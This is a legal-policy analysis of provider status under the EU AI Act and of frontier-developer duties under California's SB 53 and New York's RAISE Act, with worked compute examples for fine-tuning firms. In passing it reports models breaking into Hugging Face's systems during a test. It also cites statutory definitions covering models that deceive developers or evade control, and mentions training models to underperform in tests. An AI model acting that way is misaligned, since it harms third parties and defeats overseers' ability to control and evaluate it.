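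The Commission infers this from recital 97, which does not state that the duties apply to all other in-house use. The recital only exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving others and do not affect anyone's rights. The insurer could argue that it has not placed the model on the market, because the definition requires supplying it to someone. But the exemption would hardly be needed if in-house use were always outside the Act.

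The recital concerns a company's "own model", so a bank that uses Mistral's model internally does not become its provider this way. The bank might become the provider if the developer had excluded the EU market, because the market-exclusion rule also applies when a firm puts a system into service. Under Article 3, that includes supplying the system for the firm's own use.

### Is an unreleased research model covered?

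Whether the AI Act covers models used only in-house became an urgent question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's report on the incident found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published by Lawfare in September, argues that the Act may cover such models even if their developers never release them. Andrš considers the question especially important if AI systems begin to create their own successors, since much of that work would happen inside the companies.

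*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the fullest legal case for covering in-house use. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, begins by noting that the Act covers AI systems once a company puts them into service, which includes its own use in the EU, but covers general-purpose models only once they are placed on the market. A company could therefore argue that its in-house model is outside the Act.

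Pistillo's main reply is that companies rarely use a model on its own. To write code or run experiments, the model needs tools, permissions and an interface, which together make it part of a system. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on weak, narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

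Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that any use in a company's own business counts as placing on the market. An EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines commercial activity to include such use. But Pistillo doubts this reading, because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

The Act has two exceptions for research. One, Article 2(6), exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it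 would be exempt, but an AI agent that helps build the company's next commercial model would not. The analogy is loose, and EU data protection law supports a broader reading, since one of its recitals counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific.

The other exception, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. It is the best reply to Andrš, at least for the July incident, which happened during a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes from this exception that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, instead considers the incident reportable, though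 future ones may not be.

Pistillo accepts that testing before in-house use begins is exempt. The exemption is harder to apply if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for other work when the test took place, because in-house use would already have begun.

If only staff in San Francisco use a model, it is hard to see how the company has put it into service "in the Union". The Act also applies to foreign companies when a system's output is used in the EU, but that provision refers to systems, not models. Pistillo's main argument also relies on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. Apollo Research itself acknowledges that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models.

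The Commission may have an easier route, because it treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a research model and a released model came from the same run, the Commission could treat the research model as a version of the one already on the market, whose risks the provider must assess throughout its life. This would not work for a model that has its own pre-training run and is never released. Such a model is probably outside the Act if the company only tests it or uses it only outside Europe, but the company would be unwise to assume so if staff in an EU office use it to build products.

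### Commissioned, shared and rebranded models

Commissioned models are the clearest case, because Article 3 itself makes the company that orders a model the provider if it releases the model under its own name. The company needs the contractor's training records, so it should secure them in the contract. A contractor that keeps the right to sell the same model to others would seem to be a provider as well, at least if it sold the model first. Neither the Act nor the guidelines explain how the two would share the compliance work.

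If the contractor starts from an existing open model, the project looks more like a modification. The one-third criterion would then apply, and the contractor's compute would count as the company's own.

When several universities and companies each build part of a model as a consortium, the European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Article 3 allows both, since it covers legal persons and any "other body". But a coordinating university may have trained little of the model, and the guidelines do not specify whether the other members share its liability or whose turnover sets the maximum fine. The members would benefit from naming a provider in their agreement, although their choice would not bind the Commission. A website does not become the provider merely by hosting the finished model.

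Selling someone else's model under a new name is the least settled case. A reseller that puts its brand on a finished model has not developed it or had it developed, so under Article 3 it is probably not the provider. Article 25 makes a firm the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its name on one already on the market, but the Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. This reading also fits the guidelines, under which the developer is the provider once it has supplied the model to another firm in the EU. If the reseller sells a chatbot rather than the model itself, it is still the provider of that system.

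The developer might object that it never marketed the model under its own name, which is also part of the definition. A strict reading could then leave the model with no provider, a result the Commission would certainly resist. The reseller's position is weaker if it ordered the model before training began, paid for the training or set the specifications, because it then looks like a customer that had the model developed. If the developer has excluded the EU, the market-exclusion rule doesn't expressly cover a reseller that offers the bare model there through an API. The rule mentions only firms that build a model into a system, though the Commission would have every reason to apply it to this reseller as well.

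## California and New York: a higher line and a revenue test

A developer that keeps its model out of Europe may still have duties under American state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three states' laws.

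### The statutes as they stand

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which applies only to foundation models, a term close to the EU's general-purpose models. Under the statute, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Both integer and floating-point operations count. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data or most of the other items in the Commission's annex, so the same model could have different compute totals under EU and California law.

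Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025. She complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as the final version. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with definitions that match California's almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the original version will never apply.

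That version covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. It had no revenue test. A separate clause covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the amendment removed it.

Losing the clause probably makes little difference to small projects. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32B Qwen model cost a few thousand dollars, far below the $5 million minimum. The clause mattered more for developers that spend heavily on a student model.

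If the same company trained both models, the amended law still covers the teacher. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. A large frontier developer must also manage the risks of using the model in-house. The state laws are clearer on this point than the AI Act, under which the status of unreleased models is disputed. But a student model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without the report that a frontier model requires.

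### Duties on either side of $500 million

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies and subsidiaries, so a small laboratory owned by a large group counts as large. The duties are similar in both states:

| Duty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
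|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts only | Also summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its own framework |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
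| Send the state summaries of risks from in-house use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A system card, the document developers often publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

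The framework takes much more work. In it, a large developer has to explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The developer sets its own thresholds but must then follow them, and California and New York can penalise it if it doesn't.

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A critical safety incident is harm of that kind, or a death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer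 to get around safeguards, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it in California and within 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer that fails to register can owe another $1,000 a day. In both states, the main penalties apply only to large developers. The acts also impose duties on smaller frontier developers, such as one with $50 million in revenue, but set no civil penalty for ignoring them. Employees of these smaller developers have a stronger remedy in California, where they can sue over retaliation, ask for an injunction and recover their legal fees.

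These fines are small for large developers. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2 percent of it for one violation in California. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for the same company is about €15 million, and it is higher for companies with more turnover.

### A small firm fine-tunes a very large model

Suppose a legal-software company with $50 million in revenue fine-tunes an open model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The fine-tuning takes 10^22 FLOP, or about 7,000 hours on one H100, and costs roughly $14,000.

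The fine-tuned model is fairly clearly a frontier model. Both statutes count the original training run, which is already twice the threshold, and they expressly cover modifications to "a preceding foundation model".

It is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer. Both statutes define one as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the narrow reading, only the company's own compute counts, so it has no duties because it used a ten-thousandth of the threshold. On the broad reading, the definition also incorporates the rule for counting a model's compute, which includes the original training run. The company would then become a frontier developer by spending $14,000.

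The narrow reading seems better because it would be odd to ask how much compute "the person" had used if everyone else's counted too. California's legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In favor of the broad reading, the reference to "the person" may be there to cover a developer that has started a large run but not finished it. The broad reading also prevents a company from avoiding the law by starting from someone else's weights.

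Justin Curl, an adviser to New Mexico's attorney general, leans towards the broad reading in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025). He thinks the statute seems to include the base model's compute, so Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. He relies on the definition of the model and doesn't discuss the words about what "the person has used". His example also needs a much larger base model than Qwen-2.5 72B, which took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a twelfth of the threshold. No ordinary fine-tune of that version would produce a frontier model on either reading.

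Even on the broad reading, the legal-software company would have only the basic duties. It might not have to publish the report, because that duty applies to a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Neither statute defines that phrase, and a light fine-tune on contracts may not qualify. The company would still have to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, tell the employees responsible for safety about their rights.

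Under the EU's one-third criterion, the company would have to use more than 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP before it became the provider. The table shows how the answers change if it raises money and trains the model much further:

| Company's own training | California and New York, narrow reading | California and New York, broad reading | EU, one-third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | No duties | Basic duties | Not a provider |
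| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | Basic duties | Provider, with the full systemic-risk duties |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties | Basic duties | Provider, with the full systemic-risk duties |

The state threshold can be stricter than the EU limit. The EU limit rises with the compute used to train the original model, while the state threshold is fixed, and the two are equal for an original trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company instead added 2 × 10^26 FLOP to a model trained with as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, it would be a frontier developer in both states but would stay under the EU limit of about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

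By the earlier estimates, Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 took 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Both are above the EU's threshold but well below the American one, so the revenue of Cursor or its new owner doesn't matter here.

New York can settle the fine-tuning question more easily than California can, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act. Under California's statute, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition of a frontier model, though Curl describes the department as able to update the definition itself. An earlier draft of California's bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

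### Federal attempts to displace state law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or order has displaced either law. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order does not repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to win in court.

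A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California and New York may both accept a federal scheme for reporting incidents in place of their own.

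Developers would be unwise to wait for Congress, because New York is already preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, and the state has opened registration ahead of the 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Should duties follow the firm or the model?

A developer's duties under the AI Act depend on its model, while under the state laws they also depend on the developer's size. Suppose a start-up has $3 billion from investors, no sales, and a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In California and New York, it has the basic duties but does not have to write a safety framework. In the EU, it has the same systemic-risk duties as Google.

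The main argument for a revenue test is that safety work costs money. A firm needs specialists to write a safety framework and more of them to carry it out, and a firm with $50 million in revenue may have no one to spare. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million would be around a third of that firm's revenue. Revenue is also easy to check, and a company knows on 1 January whether it exceeded the limit in the previous year. California's legislators raised the limit from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, so political bargaining also helped set the figure.

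Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53, despite its flaws, could serve as a common model for the states. The libertarian think tank worries that each state will choose its own definition and that developers will need a different compliance programme for each. New York's decision to copy California's definitions gives the argument some support, though the two states' deadlines, registration rules and penalties still differ.

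The argument for basing the rules on the model alone is that a company's revenue doesn't affect what its model can do. If the start-up's model can help someone attack a power grid, the attack does the same harm whether or not the company has sold anything. California's legislature accepted part of this argument, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The EU approach also benefits a firm that builds on the model, because someone must have assessed the model, whoever made it.

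In practice, the compute threshold already excludes most small firms. At the same rates as in the fine-tuning example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours and costs $140 million. A company with $50 million in revenue would need outside money to pay for that, and a company that can raise $140 million for one training run can probably afford to write a framework, which weakens the case for exempting it. The revenue test would be much more useful under the broad reading of the fine-tuning rule, because that reading covers firms that have spent very little.

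Even there, the test could burden the wrong companies. Airbnb would have the full duties for fine-tuning a frontier model, while a well-funded laboratory without sales would have only the basic ones for building it. Curl proposes counting the base model's compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, though someone would have to define "substantial".

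Spending on AI is probably a better measure than revenue because it at least reflects whether a company is in the business of building large models. New York's original test, which was based on spending, would have covered a laboratory without sales and left out a hotel platform that had only fine-tuned a model. According to Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill would use no compute threshold and would cover anyone who had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. However, spending is harder to audit than revenue, especially when a company owns its chips or gets them cheaply from an investor, and the same amount buys more compute each year.

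### Claude models below 10^26

The higher compute threshold can miss models that advance the frontier of AI capabilities. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

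The disclosure means most of those models are not frontier models under SB 53, so Anthropic did not have to publish the statutory report when it released them. The company is probably still a frontier developer because of its other models, but the framework the law requires does not have to cover its non-frontier models either. If Anthropic applies its safety policies to every Claude model anyway, it does so by choice.

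Outsiders can't easily tell which of a company's models the law covers. The report that California and New York require doesn't include training compute, and neither does New York's registration form as the statute describes it. If a developer releases a model without the report, the public can't tell whether the model was below the threshold or the developer broke the law. In the EU, the Commission receives a compute figure with each notification. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing such information puts a laboratory at a competitive disadvantage, which is why most keep it secret.

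The compute threshold, which he also blames for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, is at most part of the explanation. Even if a frontier model had been involved, the break-in would have been a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if someone had died or been injured, if the harm had reached the catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. A break-in of that kind doesn't seem to involve injury or catastrophic harm, and whether the model deceived its developer in this way is debatable. Lowering the threshold would cover more models but would not change what counts as an incident.

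Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it would single out the most advanced models. McCandlish's disclosed figures suggest that this change would now exempt some of those models from the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate them individually to cover them. The figures are probably the best evidence so far against the proposal.

### Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25

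Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. He admits that he doesn't know the competitors' figures, so the comparison is a guess, and it flatters Anthropic. The admission that the rule would cover Anthropic's own models is more persuasive.

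The same figure appears in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

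Sacks has a point about cost. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the rates used above, which many start-ups can raise, and the price is falling. But his objection is strongest against a compute threshold used alone. If the rule applies only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, a start-up can pass 10^25 FLOP without taking on the duties. A size test is therefore much more necessary when the compute threshold is low, and so is choosing carefully whether to measure size by revenue or spending.

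California's legislators are already considering one such combination. SB 27, a bill introduced on 7 December, would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would limit the share of compute these developers could use for that research, and delay the use of new models to automate it. They advised one of the bill's sponsors and support the bill because they want AI development to slow down. The spending test would exclude nearly every start-up Sacks might worry about.

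SB 53 itself could also change through its annual review. The California Department of Technology used its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page to invite comments until 1 June 2026, and it must give the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the department is to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers could apply a threshold of 10^25 before training just as they can the present one, but outsiders could verify it only if developers had to publish their compute.

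Lowering the threshold would bring most recent Claude models back under the law, at least those above 10^25. But better algorithms would eventually let developers train capable models below the new threshold too, and McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research. Neither state's definition of a frontier model includes either measure.

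## Choices for a firm that does not train large models

A firm that builds on another company's model can work out its position by answering five questions in order, since each answer determines which rule or number to use next. For example, Kalina, an invented payroll-software company in Ostrava with 150 employees and €30 million in annual turnover, wants to add an assistant that answers questions from its customers' employees about pay, leave and contracts. It plans to build the assistant on Qwen-2.5 72B, which Alibaba trained with about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

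| Question | Kalina's answer | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is the original model general-purpose? | Yes, because it generates text and is far above 10^23 FLOP | The Act for the definition, the guidelines for the compute test |
| Is it in the systemic-risk class? | Apparently not, since it is below 10^25 FLOP and there is no known designation | The Act |
| Who supplies it to the EU? | Alibaba, which offers it for public download | The Act, but the rule on models that exclude the EU is only in the guidelines |
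| How much compute will the change use? | It depends on the plan | The guidelines for the one-third criterion, the Act for the 10^25 line |
| Whose name goes on the result? | Kalina's | The Act |

Kalina should settle the third question before its engineers start work. If the developer has excluded the EU, Kalina could become the model's provider without training anything, and would probably have no right to use the model there. In that case, Kalina would do better to pick another model.

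The name a model is released under matters less here, because Kalina is selling its own assistant. If a bank hired Kalina to retrain the model and released the result under the bank's name, any provider duties for the model would fall on the bank.

### Three plans for the assistant

Under the first plan, Kalina trains nothing and relies on written instructions and retrieval from each customer's staff handbook.

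The second plan is a modest fine-tune on 500 million tokens of support conversations and labour law. Three passes over the data take

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The third plan is to train the model on another 7 trillion tokens. Kalina has far less text than that of its own, so it would have to add a huge collection of public documents in many languages. The costs below are based on 40 percent utilisation and $2 an hour for an H100.

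| | Retrieval and prompting | Modest fine-tune | Heavy further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip rental | None | About $900 | About $4.2 million |
| Share of the original's compute | None | 0.008% | 39% |
| Combined total | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Kalina's position | Provider of the assistant only | Provider of the assistant only | Also provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk |

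Real companies have reached similar conclusions about the first plan. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own brand, using only prompts and retrieval. The company decided it was not a model provider. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks, went further and classed itself as only a distributor, backed by a law firm's opinion. That is plausible for the models but harder to defend for the agents, because the agents include Unique AI's own software.

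The third plan crosses two thresholds. Kalina, a payroll company, would have to notify the Commission when it committed to the training run. It could argue that its model is far from the most advanced because it would use about 1/87 of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Kalina would have to meet the full systemic-risk duties until the Commission agreed.

Starting from a smaller model would avoid most of this. If Kalina trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on the same 7 trillion tokens, it would pay $1.9 million and use about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still 39 percent of the compute used to train the original model, so Kalina would be a provider. But the combined total would be about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the systemic-risk threshold, so Kalina would have only the ordinary duties.

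### What each lever costs

| Lever | Benefit | Price | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original model with published compute | Avoids the fallback limit, which for Qwen-2.5 72B is 78 times lower | Rules out many of the strongest closed models | Guidelines |
| Lighter methods | Prompting needs no training, and LoRA takes about a third less compute than full fine-tuning | The model may not learn enough about a new field | Guidelines |
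| Tuning hosted by the original provider | The original provider is probably the modifier | Fees, dependence on one supplier, and sending it the data | A footnote in the guidelines |
| A compute budget with a margin | An estimation error does not take the firm over the limit | Nearly half the permitted training | Guidelines, except for the 10^25 line |
| Logs across successive runs | Evidence of how much compute the firm used | Staff time | No duty for a firm that is not a provider, but useful under the Act's rule on fines |
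| Contract terms | Documents, and warning of incidents and changes | Bargaining power | Partly the Act |

Published compute figures matter more when a firm fine-tunes a model repeatedly. If Kalina repeated its modest fine-tune every month and the Commission added the runs together, Kalina would need 4,000 runs, or about 333 years, to reach the one-third limit based on Alibaba's figures. If Kalina could not establish the original model's compute, it would reach the fallback limit after 52 runs, or a little over four years.

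Hosted tuning is less certain. It helps Kalina if the supplier keeps control of the weights. But in a newer FAQ, the AI Office also considers who has operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary on a digital-policy site. Kalina would run the assistant, so that factor could count against it.

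A compute budget has to allow for errors in two estimates. The guidelines accept a 30 percent error, so the original model may have used only 70 percent of its reported compute, C, while Kalina's own training may use 130 percent of the planned amount, M. To stay below a third even then, Kalina needs

1.3 × M ≤ (0.7 × C) / 3, or M ≤ 0.18 × C

For Qwen-2.5 72B, that is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.2 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion. Alibaba has published the inputs for the calculation, so Kalina could justify a smaller margin for the original model. But the 3.2-trillion-token budget also keeps the combined total below 10^25 FLOP if Alibaba's figure is right. If Kalina trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, it would meet the one-third limit but produce a model with a combined total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would be unclear who, if anyone, had the provider's duties for that model.

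CMS advises firms that stay below the threshold to record why. The European Commission can fine model providers for intentional or negligent infringements, according to its *Article 101* page, so a calculation made before training would help Kalina show that it had taken care. Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach, in which a firm documents every adaptation as if it might become a provider, and a more pragmatic one, in which it documents only changes that clearly alter the model or pass the compute limit. The cautious approach is the better choice for Kalina, because a short entry for each run takes little effort.

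The entry should include safety test results from before and after training. In experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on customer messages has weakened models' safeguards, and a firm could not detect this from a compute log.

### What a contract can and cannot do

The IT company that Endal and colleagues describe had trouble getting documentation from OpenAI. Kalina may have the same trouble with Alibaba, which released Qwen-2.5 before August 2025 and so has until August 2027 to comply with the model rules. If Qwen-2.5's licence counts as open source, Alibaba may never owe Kalina this documentation under those rules. Endal and colleagues point out that nobody has explained how a firm that substantially modifies such an older model should meet its own duties before August 2027.

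A firm that buys access through an API can at least ask for better terms. It should request the original's training compute, or written confirmation that it exceeds a stated figure, because the standard documentation need not include it. It should also ask for:

- confirmation of whether the model is in the systemic-risk class
- notice before the supplier replaces or withdraws the model
- a named contact for incidents, with deadlines for both sides

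The incident clause also helps the supplier, which would want to know if Kalina's copy leaked. A systemic-risk provider must report serious incidents, which in the European Commission's view include serious cybersecurity breaches and the theft of a model's parameters. But a small company has little power to change a large supplier's standard terms, and someone who downloads a model usually has to accept the licence as it stands.

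A firm can't use a contract to make someone else the provider of a general-purpose model. The parties can agree on who pays for documentation or who compensates whom after a fine, but the Commission decides who the provider is from the facts. However, when a company puts its name on an existing high-risk system, the Act lets the parties agree to allocate the obligations differently.

### Planning within the rule and planning around it

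Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that saves a company money and complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Their examples include distilling a large model into one below the compute threshold, choosing benchmarks that make a model look weak, and training a model to underperform in tests. These examples are mostly predictions, since Yew et al. found little evidence so far of companies doing this under the AI Act.

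One way to distinguish such conduct from ordinary planning is to ask whether an arrangement changes the model or only the amount of compute counted. Retrieval would leave the original model unchanged, while choosing the smaller Qwen would give Kalina a smaller and probably less capable model. The Commission set a high threshold so that most firms could adapt models without becoming providers, and Kalina does nothing wrong by using that freedom.

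Suppose Kalina wants the 7-trillion-token model without the duties. It trains on half the data and passes the weights to a sister company, which trains on the other half. Each company uses less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. But the final model is the same as if Kalina had done all the training, its total training compute is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither company has assessed its risks.

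Yew and colleagues also give the example of a firm that uses prompts instead of fine-tuning so that it can deny having substantially modified a high-risk system. Prompting is usually cheaper and simpler, so choosing it is only weak evidence of this motive. The choice becomes suspect when the prompts produce the same risky change that fine-tuning would have.

Splitting the training run would be risky for Kalina even if it fitted the wording of the guidelines. The Commission assesses each case individually, so it could conclude that the sister company was acting for Kalina and add the two runs together. Since Kalina had not notified it, the Commission could then designate the model and backdate the duties. The split would then have left Kalina non-compliant for a period without any benefit.

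The Commission could also fine Kalina up to €15 million, which is half its annual turnover. An internal memo explaining why the companies split the run would be good evidence that the infringement was intentional. A firm that made a mistake while following the guidelines in good faith would be in a much better position, because the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

The European Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines without new legislation as technology and the market develop. A corporate structure built around the one-third figure could suddenly lose its purpose. Retrieval would stay within any limit on training compute, because it uses none.

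### When it makes sense to be a provider

If the heavily trained assistant is much better than the alternatives, Kalina may decide that it is worth accepting a provider's ordinary duties. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, those duties would cover only Kalina's own training and the data it added. Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, call the ordinary duties manageable and note that companies need most of the required records for other reasons.

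Good cost figures are scarce. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing an AI system or model into compliance costs up to €400,000, or adds up to 17 percent to development costs. Neither figure is specific to model providers or to modifiers with limited duties. Seventeen percent of the $1.9 million cost of the training run would be about $320,000. Kalina would probably pay less than that for ordinary documentation but could pay far more for the systemic-risk duties, which continue for as long as it offers the model.

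In return, Kalina could tell customers exactly who was responsible for the model and what Kalina itself had added. That may help it sell to public bodies and large employers, which tend to ask about this before they let software read personnel files. The Commission also expects companies that sign the Code of Practice to earn more trust, but it offers no evidence that customers reward them.

Signing the code has clearer benefits with the regulator. The AI Office will mainly check whether a signatory keeps its commitments, and the Commission may reduce a fine because of them. A provider that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses these benefits for the chapters it omits.

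For a firm with no compliance department, the code is probably the cheaper option, because others have already worked out which measures are adequate. But the European Commission describes it as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready.

The AI Office also encourages providers to contact it informally during training, especially if the model may pose systemic risk. Doing so could keep Kalina from spending $4.2 million on a model it then can't afford to offer. The office's advice would not bind the Court of Justice, and Kalina should keep a written record of what each side said.

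Kalina could reduce its ordinary duties further by publishing the modified 32-billion-parameter model under a free and open-source licence, if Alibaba's terms allowed that. Kalina would then be exempt from the two documentation duties and could still sell optional support. However, competitors could also use the model, which cost Kalina $1.9 million to train.

Under the modest fine-tuning plan, Kalina would gain little from trying to qualify as a provider. It can't choose that status, which depends on the facts, and a €400,000 compliance programme would make no sense for a $900 training run. Kalina can voluntarily keep records similar to a provider's and show them to customers.

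### Duties that apply without any training

Suppose a customer now asks Kalina for a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act treats such tools as high-risk, however little compute the company has used. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has only written prompts, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed what the system is for.

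The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out this rule and two others. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, or if it substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. If Kalina builds its own ranking tool on Qwen, it is the provider regardless of these rules because it developed the system itself.

The provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation and instructions, put the system through a conformity assessment and attach a CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. These obligations start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Mayer Brown explains that a system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Kalina updates its product every month, so it can't count on this exemption.

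The boundary is less clear when someone in human resources uses a general assistant provided by their employer to summarise CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. He wrote his paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, but the concern seems fair. Under the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026, as Mayer Brown describes it, pointing a person to relevant information may count as only preparatory, while a specific recommendation would play a decisive role. Summarising CVs might therefore be acceptable even where ranking them would not be.

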